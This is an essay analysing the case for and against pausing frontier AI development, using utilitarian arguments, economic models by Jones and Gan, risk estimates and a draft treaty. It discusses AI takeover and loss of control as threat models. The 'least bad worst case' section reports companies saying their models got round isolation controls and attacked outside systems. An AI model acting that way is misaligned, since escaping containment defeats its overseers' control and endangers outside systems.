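Barnett thinks the usual utilitarian case for delay is undermined by the possibility that AI systems that killed everyone would go on to settle the stars, which nobody would be left to do after an asteroid. Utilitarians count wellbeing wherever it occurs, so if AI systems could have lives worth living, a universe full of them might be worth about as much as one full of people. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but in Barnett's view most people alive have more to gain from faster medical progress than to lose from a modest risk of AI takeover. He concludes that those who ask for delay on utilitarian grounds are really relying on loyalty to the human species. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considered three moral outlooks and thought that only one clearly favoured a long delay, and he did not find that one compelling.

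Some of his critics reply that AI systems may never be conscious. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI risk accept theories on which a computer could be conscious. The objection that some successors would be much better than others is harder for him to answer. A system that seized power by force in the next few years seems unlikely to be a good one, whereas people who took their time could think about which minds to create. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly suggested that the kind of beings that come to exist may matter much more than their number. Barnett compares an AI takeover to the replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone also dies. But parents raise the children who replace them and pass on many of their values, and the children don't usually take their place by killing them.

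Barnett's main defence is that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would contain more wellbeing than a human one, so utilitarians should suspend judgement instead of treating delay as the default. Uncertainty alone does not justify suspending judgement. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the successors' lives would be as valuable as ours and a 50 per cent chance that they would be worth nothing. A takeover then loses half the value of the future in expectation, and reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth five million years of delay instead of ten million. The two futures have equal expected value only if the successors' lives might be more valuable than ours, by enough to exactly offset the chance that they are less valuable. If their lives were worth 1 per cent less on average, a one-point reduction would be worth 100,000 years of delay. If they were worth 1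 per cent more, a strict utilitarian should welcome the takeover.

A utilitarian who can't tell which is true has a strong reason to find out before doing anything irreversible. One critic recommended delay for this purpose. Barnett rightly objects that people would die because of the delay, but on Bostrom's figures those lives are a tiny part of what is at stake.

Most campaigners are not utilitarians. Barnett imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everybody alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everybody suffers horribly for two years and dies, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. That suggests there are limits to what people would sacrifice to preserve the species. It is much weaker evidence of how they would feel about an AI catastrophe, which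 might come without the century of utopia. Barnett accepts that somebody can consistently value the survival of humanity for its own sake. A campaigner who does should say so, and not present her conclusion as the result of an impartial calculation.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected wellbeing and must decide how long to run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, but the figures below come from the 2023 version.

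In Jones's first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending the world. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner runs the AI. If the risk were 2 per cent, the cost would be 12 per cent and the planner would shut the AI down immediately.

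Even at a 1 per cent risk, the planner eventually stops, because as people get richer they value their lives more relative to extra consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk then equals the gain from the AI. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to her wellbeing however rich she already is. In that case the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance that they don't.

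If γ is 2, no amount of money could raise wellbeing above 7 on a scale where an average American's life now scores 6. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

In Jones's second model, all the risk comes when the planner adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which the planner would adopt the AI rather than never adopt it.

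| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption is not worth a risk of more than about 7 per cent. People already have most of the wellbeing that consumption can provide, and ordinary growth would add more without any risk. Medicine changes the result because additional years of life don't lose their value as additional consumption does. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200, and the planner will accept a risk of more than a quarter even if γ is 3. The results of Bostrom's 2026 model also depend mainly on longer lives.

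Rich and poor people should also view the gamble differently. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half times her annual consumption. A 2 per cent risk is then as bad for her as losing 5 per cent of her consumption, so she would accept it for 10 per cent growth, although the average American would refuse. Campaigners in rich countries should therefore not assume that people in poorer countries would share their caution if they had the same information.

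In this model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner stops discounting, because a longer future is at stake. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* complained that Jones makes risky options look too good by leaving out digital people and the vast future that extinction would destroy. But if AI halves the death rate as well as making people richer, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

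This is because Jones's planner has to choose between AI now and AI never. If the same AI were available ten years later at half the risk, later generations would lose very little by waiting and would be much more likely to exist. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and that his calculations apply once it can't. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* extends Jones's model for effective altruists and adds the option of a pause. Houlden found a mistake in his code in August 2025, and the corrected results include cases in which pausing is better than not pausing.

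Changing other assumptions can greatly lower the acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also considers a benevolent planner who faces a single risk of extinction when AI takes over, but this planner accepts the risk only if it is below 0.28 per cent. Because their answers range from 0.28 to 95 per cent, such models are more useful for explaining why people disagree about a pause than for setting a limit on risk.

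### One chance in a million

Häggström's one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people came to 8,000 expected deaths. He also does the calculation with future people included. Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, so the same chance of extinction comes to 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or ten billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive. With Bostrom's largest estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or live as digital minds, even a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup> comes to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström points out that nobody could live by such figures. He thinks a pedestrian who crosses the street has a greater than one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

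However, multiplying a small chance by a large loss is not always absurd. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applied the method to the collider at Brookhaven. One safety analysis had set an upper limit on the risk equivalent to 120 expected deaths over ten years. With six billion people alive at the time, that is about one chance in 50 million of destroying the Earth. A factory expected to kill 120 of its neighbours would probably be refused a licence. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) used the same method for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and noted that risk-averse people would consider the danger at least as bad as the expected deaths imply.

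It is hard to know where to stop giving weight to small chances of huge benefits. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers tomorrow to give a huge number of people happy lives. If you think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, he can promise to help a thousand quadrillion people, and the expected value of paying him is a thousand happy lives. Unless your credence falls as fast as his promises grow, he can always name a number large enough to make paying worthwhile. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is enough reason to believe in God.

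Philosophers call the principle that gets the victim into trouble "fanaticism". It holds that for any certain good, however great, and any probability, however small, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call almost the same principle "recklessness" and show that any theory that avoids it has other implausible implications.

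They imagine that God has given a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. She accepts. He then offers 100 years at a probability a thousandth lower, then 1,000 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and barely changes the odds, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket is for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and she dies that night.

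Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, she should take the final ticket. On a timid theory, she may refuse one of the exchanges, however large a prize the devil offers, even though the probability of winning hardly changes. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Someone with such preferences might pay for each exchange and then pay again to get her first ticket back.

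Timidity comes most naturally from a ceiling on value, like the one in Jones's model when γ is 2. A ceiling is plausible for the value of one person's spending but much less so for the value of saving lives, since it implies that once enough people are safe, rescuing another million adds almost nothing. Oddly, it also implies that what happened long ago in a distant galaxy can affect what we should do now, because happy lives there may already have brought the total close to the ceiling. But reckless theories have odd results too, since they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however slight, above any certain finite good.

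A simpler proposal is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. This gives us a reason to refuse the mugger, but it also weakens the case for wearing seat belts, because the chance of dying on a single short drive is below that threshold. It also ignores small risks that add up. If each of 10,000 training runs had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a regulator who ignored each of them would accept a total risk of about 1 per cent. The regulator could assess all the runs together, but then whether a risk counts would depend on how the regulator grouped the runs. And wherever the threshold is, a tiny difference in probability could determine whether a risk justifies an enormous sacrifice or none.

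*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory fails when the values at stake are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. This is sensible advice about Pascal's mugger, but it is less useful to someone facing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, because she can't easily tell whether decision theory still works in her case.

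### Whose argument is Pascalian?

Most advocates of a pause are plainly not victims of Pascal's mugging, though opponents sometimes say they are. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström denied that his argument was like Pascal's, because he put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, and his later estimate was higher.

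Even a 1 per cent risk is large by the standards of ordinary policy. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The bitter disagreements over lockdowns were not about whether that risk was too small to consider.

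Even if the risk of catastrophe is high, though, a pause may not reduce it much. Barnett says he would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if a five-year delay cut the risk by about ten percentage points, but he finds an effect that large implausible. He would reject the delay if it cut the risk by only 0.001 points. Among people now alive, that smaller cut would save 80,000 lives in expectation, while the delay could lead to as many as 310 million more deaths if superintelligence would otherwise have ended almost all deaths. By Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic, however, the same cut would justify a 10,000-year delay. Campaigners who use this arithmetic to answer doubts that a pause would work are starting to argue like the mugger.

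Her own chance of making a difference is also very small. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a pause would halve it, and a movement of 10,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of winning one. The movement then has a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each member's equal share of that is one in 20 million. Acting on such odds need not make her a fanatic, since voters in large elections face similar ones, and any movement with a reasonable chance of success has to be made up of people who each contribute a little. A one in 20 million chance of saving everyone now alive also amounts to 400 lives saved in expectation, so she can justify her effort without counting future generations, provided that the campaign does no harm.

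Some arguments for going faster are open to the same suspicion. In 2003 Bostrom thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1 per cent chance to breakthroughs that would let people then alive share in the settlement of the universe. They might enjoy billions of years of experience, and he argued that so large a benefit could outweigh its low probability for someone who maximises expected value. But someone who reasons this way should also trade her remaining 40 years for a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion years, since that chance is worth 100 years in expectation. Jones found a similar problem in his model when γ is 1 or less. Wellbeing then has no upper limit, and the planner will accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He called this result "unappealing" and noted that economists mostly assume a γ above 1.

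The hope of ordinary medical progress doesn't depend on very small probabilities. An old man who thinks there is one chance in five that AI will give him another ten healthy years is relying on a larger probability than the campaigner's 10 per cent, so she can't dismiss his hope as too unlikely to matter. But if he opposes a one-year pause on the ground that every second of delay means ten trillion fewer future lives, he is using only the first half of Bostrom's argument. The second half is that, on the same figures, lowering the risk by just one in a billion would make up for the whole year.

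## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Most calculations about a pause need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and published estimates range from less than half a per cent to 75 per cent. Some people conclude that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, where nobody can give well-founded probabilities for the outcomes that matter, but campaigners and governments still have to decide what to do.

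### Where the figures come from

Some figures come from surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest in 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 per cent of these respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the answers depended on the wording. Respondents asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others were asked the narrower question of how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents can't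 have had a settled view.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had "superforecasters", people who had been unusually good at predicting political and economic events, debate extinction risks with specialists for months. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent and the AI specialists' was 3 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other. Both also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Their estimates of the danger could still be right, but anyone who expects slow progress will probably also expect less danger this century.

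Other figures are one person's or one group's judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, although he considered current models low-risk. A month later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He was previously chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites two more groups, the Samotsvety forecasters and the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development.

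| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None given | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | A "catastrophic" outcome | None given | 20% |
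| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies | None given | About 50% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 18 months of development at full speed | 75% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. People could lose control of AI without dying, and the AI Futures Project's figure applies only if developers race through the most dangerous stage. But the first two rows and Irving's give probabilities for nearly the same event, and those probabilities differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

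### Whether to use them at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction through AI have no past cases to count and no such theory, so they have only personal judgement. A good record on ordinary events doesn't make their estimates much more trustworthy, because saying 1 per cent when the truth is 0.01 per cent will hardly ever lower a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

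They are right that the numbers are poor, but a government that ignores them still has to permit or forbid the next training run. If it permits the run, it is treating the risk as acceptable. Irving says that his 50 per cent is not meant to be precise. It reflects several fundamental disputes that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course. That is a good reason not to wait for agreement, but a weaker reason for saying 50 per cent, because ignorance alone does not make two outcomes equally likely. Someone just as ignorant could distinguish three outcomes (extinction, survival under the control of AI, and survival with people in charge) and give each a third.

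However, a rough figure is often enough. For people now alive, a one-year pause saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 8 per cent. Hubinger's figure is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is far below it, so the decision depends on who is right. If the pause removed half the risk, the threshold would be 1.6 per cent, and the pause would be worthwhile whether the true risk was 5 per cent or 50.

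*AI pause can be the best course of action* similarly argues that a pause can make sense even if the risk of ruin is "only" 5 per cent, against sceptics who think the risk must be above 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, a one-year pause would have to remove about a sixth of the risk to be worthwhile, which is possible but far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody knows how much of the risk a pause would remove either.

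### The least bad worst case

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a grave threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. Its looser versions give little guidance. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* without general intelligence. He argues that because nobody knows whether such intelligence helps a species survive, people who would build it have a "duty of caution". He does not want AI research abandoned, however, and the duty includes making sure that the new beings can flourish. A regulator could accept this argument without knowing whether to allow the next training run.

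The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the principle a much more exact form in 2006. It builds on Rawls's idea of making the worst position as good as possible, which decision theorists call maximin. Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case if four conditions hold:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount heavily the ones they have.
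2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Suppose a walker finds a mushroom she can't identify and has a sandwich in her bag. She doesn't know how likely it is that the mushroom is poisonous, it would taste only slightly better than the sandwich, and some mushrooms do kill people. All four conditions hold, so she should eat the sandwich. If she were starving and had no sandwich, the second condition would fail, and she might reasonably take the risk.

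The first condition mostly holds for frontier AI, because the estimates vary so widely. Whether extinction is realistic is more contentious. In 2023 Barnett found the arguments for catastrophe abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality. Since then, as the investor Geoff Ralston points out in *Stop!* (2026), several companies have reported that their models got round the controls meant to isolate them and attacked outside systems. These incidents make a loss of control more plausible, but a program that can break into a server is still far from one that could end humanity. Calling an outcome realistic is also a rough judgement about its probability. Gardiner needs a judgement of this kind to exclude cases like Pascal's mugger, so his principle does not avoid probabilities entirely.

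The second condition may hold for the young and healthy, who would lose little from a short pause, but it fails for the gravely ill. Like the starving walker, a man with a year to live has little to hope for except the possible gain, because a pause guarantees him only an early death. If he cares only about his own survival, maximin gives him no reason to prefer either option, since he dies in the worst case of both. A longer pause would put more people in his position.

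Maximin can't rank the options if we count every realistic route to extinction, because they then all have the same worst case. A race might end in extinction, and so might a pause in one country, if a less careful rival then built the dangerous system. A worldwide pause with inspections might too, if somebody cheated. If nobody cheated, the worst outcome of the pause itself would be less bad, though many people would die of diseases that AI could have cured, and the inspections might become oppressive. But a pandemic or a nuclear war could still kill everyone under any policy.

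One fix is to choose the option that makes the worst outcome least likely. People can often identify that option without knowing the probabilities. A driver doesn't need to know the chance of a crash to know that it is higher on ice. But knowing this doesn't settle how late she should be willing to arrive to avoid that extra risk, and people who disagree about a pause mostly disagree about what is worth giving up to reduce the risk.

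Gardiner's principle is therefore hard to apply if only one country pauses, because of the worst cases, or if the whole world pauses for a long time, because of the claims of the ill. It works best for a short pause that every leading developer observes, and even then mainly for people who expect to live until the pause ends.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator delays a drug to test it, patients may die waiting, but if it approves the drug at once, the drug may kill them. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. A campaigner for a pause may be thinking of a runaway AI, while her opponent is thinking of his wife's cancer, which AI might help to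 cure.

This is a good objection to any rule that forbids actions that might do grave harm. It doesn't refute Gardiner, who compares worst cases instead of forbidding them all and offers no advice when his conditions aren't met. Sunstein himself accepts something like maximin for some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions aren't too burdensome and don't create dangers of the same kind.

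### Who has to prove what

People who can't agree on the risk often argue about who has to prove their case. Ralston tells developers that there must be "clear evidence that the systems are safe" before they create AI that rapidly improves itself, and he thinks they are nowhere close to having it. There are good reasons to put the burden on developers, since they create the danger, profit from it, and have the models and the test results. American law has put the same burden on drug companies since 1938, when it began to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. Chair makers need no such permission, because a bad chair rarely kills anyone and buyers can see what they are getting.

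It also matters how much proof the developers must supply. Suppose going ahead brings a gain *G* if a system is safe and a loss *L* if it isn't, and let *p* be the chance that it isn't. Going ahead is better than stopping if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which means *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Developers must show that the risk is below 1 per cent if the loss is 99 times the gain, and below 0.01 per cent if it is 9,999 times the gain. A demand for proof of safety therefore sets a limit on risk, and somebody still has to estimate whether a system meets it. When nobody can, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that side loses.

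Developers may be unable to meet the burden. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe within decades. Proof would be harder still if Klotz is right that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, because then even a well-aligned system would be dangerous. If nobody can meet the burden, the halt becomes permanent, as it would under PauseAI's demand for a guarantee.

A campaigner also bears a burden of proof, because she wants the state to stop people from doing their work. She doesn't have to show that catastrophe is likely, but she should show that the danger is credible and that the pause she proposes would reduce it. Drug regulators divide the burden similarly. They can keep a new drug off the market without proving it harmful, but they need evidence of harm to withdraw one that patients already take. A pause would follow this pattern, since it would stop new systems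 and leave existing ones in use.

### Stopping before the danger appears

If tests could reliably show that the next model would be dangerous, developers could carry on until they did. Without such tests, developers would have to slow down well before models became dangerous. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development.

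Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have drafted a treaty based on this reasoning. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and would have to approve and monitor any that use more than 10<sup>22</sup>. They chose a low limit for the ban because nobody can predict how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they would rather set it too low than find out by passing it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

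They give two more reasons for stopping early. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections. And the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to track, and the more likely it is that some state will have built a secret data centre.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would soon make a limit on computation alone largely ineffective. They have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without being monitored.

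Unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but it also means the danger might begin far above the limit. In the discussion of *AI pause can be the best course of action*, one critic of an early pause would wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can be relied on to recognise that moment. They are probably right, but their answer supports a long halt only if the danger is large enough. They call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and expect that a halt might last for decades. If superintelligence would end almost all deaths, about 1.2 billion people, or 15 per cent of those now alive, could die during a twenty-year delay, and removing a 10 per cent risk of extinction would not make up for that.

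To justify a twenty-year halt, they must therefore assume a higher risk or smaller medical benefits, or give some weight to future generations. They do think the risk is higher, because they believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They would also let world leaders end the halt sooner, and they say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially.

Part of the plan may also be out of date. The treaty is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, but Amodei said in September 2026 that AI systems were already doing more of the work of building their successors. That is a reason to hurry, but also to doubt that limits on training would still be enough.

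### Whether a pause would ever end

Someone who doesn't trust the probabilities has a reason to prefer a pause, because people can lift a pause later but nobody can undo an extinction. That reason is much weaker if the pause would become permanent.

In 2023 Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would delay the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He expected them to keep extending a temporary pause because he doubted that anyone would prove advanced AI safe. He gave the example of Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power stations for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually closed all of its stations. He also cited the United States, where building a nuclear power station is legal but strict regulation has helped to keep nuclear capacity flat since 1990.

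Grace disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She writes that the risk of not restarting AI development for an extremely long time is low, and compares the worry to that of a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters think. She also finds it odd to sacrifice so much to keep the decision from people in the future, as if they were less capable of making it. She thinks regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much.

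A pseudonymous post on LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), takes the opposite view. It attributes AI progress to cheaper computing, which continues in the long run, and to enormous investment, which depends on momentum. It argues that a pause would frighten investors and that the money would be hard to bring back. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and thinks now may be the best chance to build it.

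Past moratoria support both sides. The biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed most of them within a couple of years, and the American government lifted its 2014 pause in funding for some dangerous virus research in 2017. Bans on cloning human beings have lasted. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, started again in 1961 and agreed in 1963 to ban all tests except those underground. Whether a moratorium lasts seems to depend a great deal on whether anybody powerful wants the activity back. Few people want to clone a human being, and Germany had other ways to make electricity when it gave up nuclear power. Many companies and governments want more capable AI, so they would press for a restart.

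Investors might become discouraged, as wolajacy fears, but this would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because computing would still get cheaper. Barnett says the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress would bring the price back down. He concludes that a ban could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state. If he is right, a permanent pause would be terrible but also hard to bring about.

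How much this matters depends on who is waiting. If governments had a 5 per cent chance of lifting a pause each year, it would have an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. With a 1 per cent chance each year, that would rise to 61 per cent. Grace is probably right that humanity could recover from a fifty-year pause. But a woman of seventy would almost certainly die before it ended, so for her it might as well be permanent.

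A pause can be designed to make it less likely to become permanent. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single company could stop frontier training and resume if others did not follow. It would keep its staff by moving them to safety research and products during the pause. A law imposing a pause could expire every two years unless legislators renewed it. Such a law might expire too early, but a pause that requires proof of safety before it ends may never end. Scher and colleagues would rather risk a pause that lasts too long. Before lifting their halt, they might want researchers to have a record of solving safety problems over several years and to agree on which methods work.

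### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when a government could guarantee both safety and a date. In his model, a regulator caps the risk of catastrophe in any month and sets a deadline for each advance. Whether developers can meet both requirements depends on how productive safety research is, the same unknown that largely determined how long it was best to wait in Bostrom's model.

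Most of the figures in his main scenario are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, about as long as a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling for three companies together is just under 5 per cent a month.

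Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all available computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Developers have the original 18 months plus 12 months of delay, or 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

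In practice developers would need some of that computing power to build the new models. Gan solves this by having them spend the first year on safety research alone and then follow their original development path a year late. Because their computing power quadruples during that year, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. At exactly 69 per cent, the total risk is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario.

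Under the plan, customers would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. Unlike in an ordinary pause, they would lose all of the first two years' value, because developers would use all their computing power for research and development until month 30. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with only seven and a half months of safety research at the start would lose customers about 4 per cent of the five-year value, and would also leave a risk of 8 per cent.

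These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another AI Futures Project judgement, that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. He assumes that companies obey the rules, that computing power doubles every six months regardless, and that the danger ends when the final model is complete. He also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the time later models were built, safety research would have to be more productive than he assumes for the plan to work.

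If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. In Gan's model, a system can cause a catastrophe in any month that it is running, and slower development means more months with dangerous systems. Without effective safety research, a rule that greatly reduced the share of computing power used for development would raise the model's estimate of the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

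Two people who disagreed about the size of the danger could both support the plan, provided they agreed that safety research works. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent instead of 75 and safety research worked equally well, the same plan would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent. For people now alive, that reduction is more than ten times what is needed to justify a year's delay.

A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. At just under 5 per cent a month, the risk could add up to 77 per cent over 30 months, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because the monthly risk stays below the ceiling until the very end.

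To enforce a ceiling on monthly risk, outside assessors would have to estimate that risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates. Inspectors could enforce limits on computing power without an estimate, although they might struggle to tell safety research from other research. These limits would fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain. Under a ceiling, the dates would depend on the progress of safety research. If that research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, his ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12, giving a rival more than a year to take the lead.

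## How a campaign for a pause could do harm

The regulator in Gan's model sets a ceiling on risk, and developers obey it. A campaigner has no such power. She can make a pause somewhat more likely, and her campaign may change other things too, such as whether people believe the next warning or how hard rival countries compete. The expected value of her campaign is therefore

(change in the chance of a pause) × (value of the pause) + (expected value of the side effects).

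People argue mostly about whether a pause would be good. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. One reader complained that the discussion hardly considered whether campaigning for a pause would do good, counting everything the campaign might lead to.

### A good pause and a bad campaign

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a pause this year would be good, worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be bad, worth −15. The expected value of the pause is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or +5. Her campaign would raise the chance of this pause by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 5, or +0.05. But she thinks that a pause in three years' time, when researchers understand the danger better, would be worth +20, and that campaigning now would lower the chance of that later pause by half a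 percentage point. That loss is worth 0.005 × 20, or 0.10. The campaign's expected value is therefore −0.05, so she has a reason not to campaign now, even though she would vote for a pause this year.

Even if she were certain that a pause now would be good, it would be worth +10 and the campaign would only break even. The total becomes positive if the campaign raises the chance of a pause now by more than two percentage points, if it lowers the chance of the later pause by less than a quarter of a point, or if the later pause is worth less than +10. Good side effects could also make it positive. Bostrom notes that calls for a pause may bring more money for safety research even if they fail, because governments and donors find funding research easier to accept than a pause. If this were worth +0.06, the total would be slightly positive.

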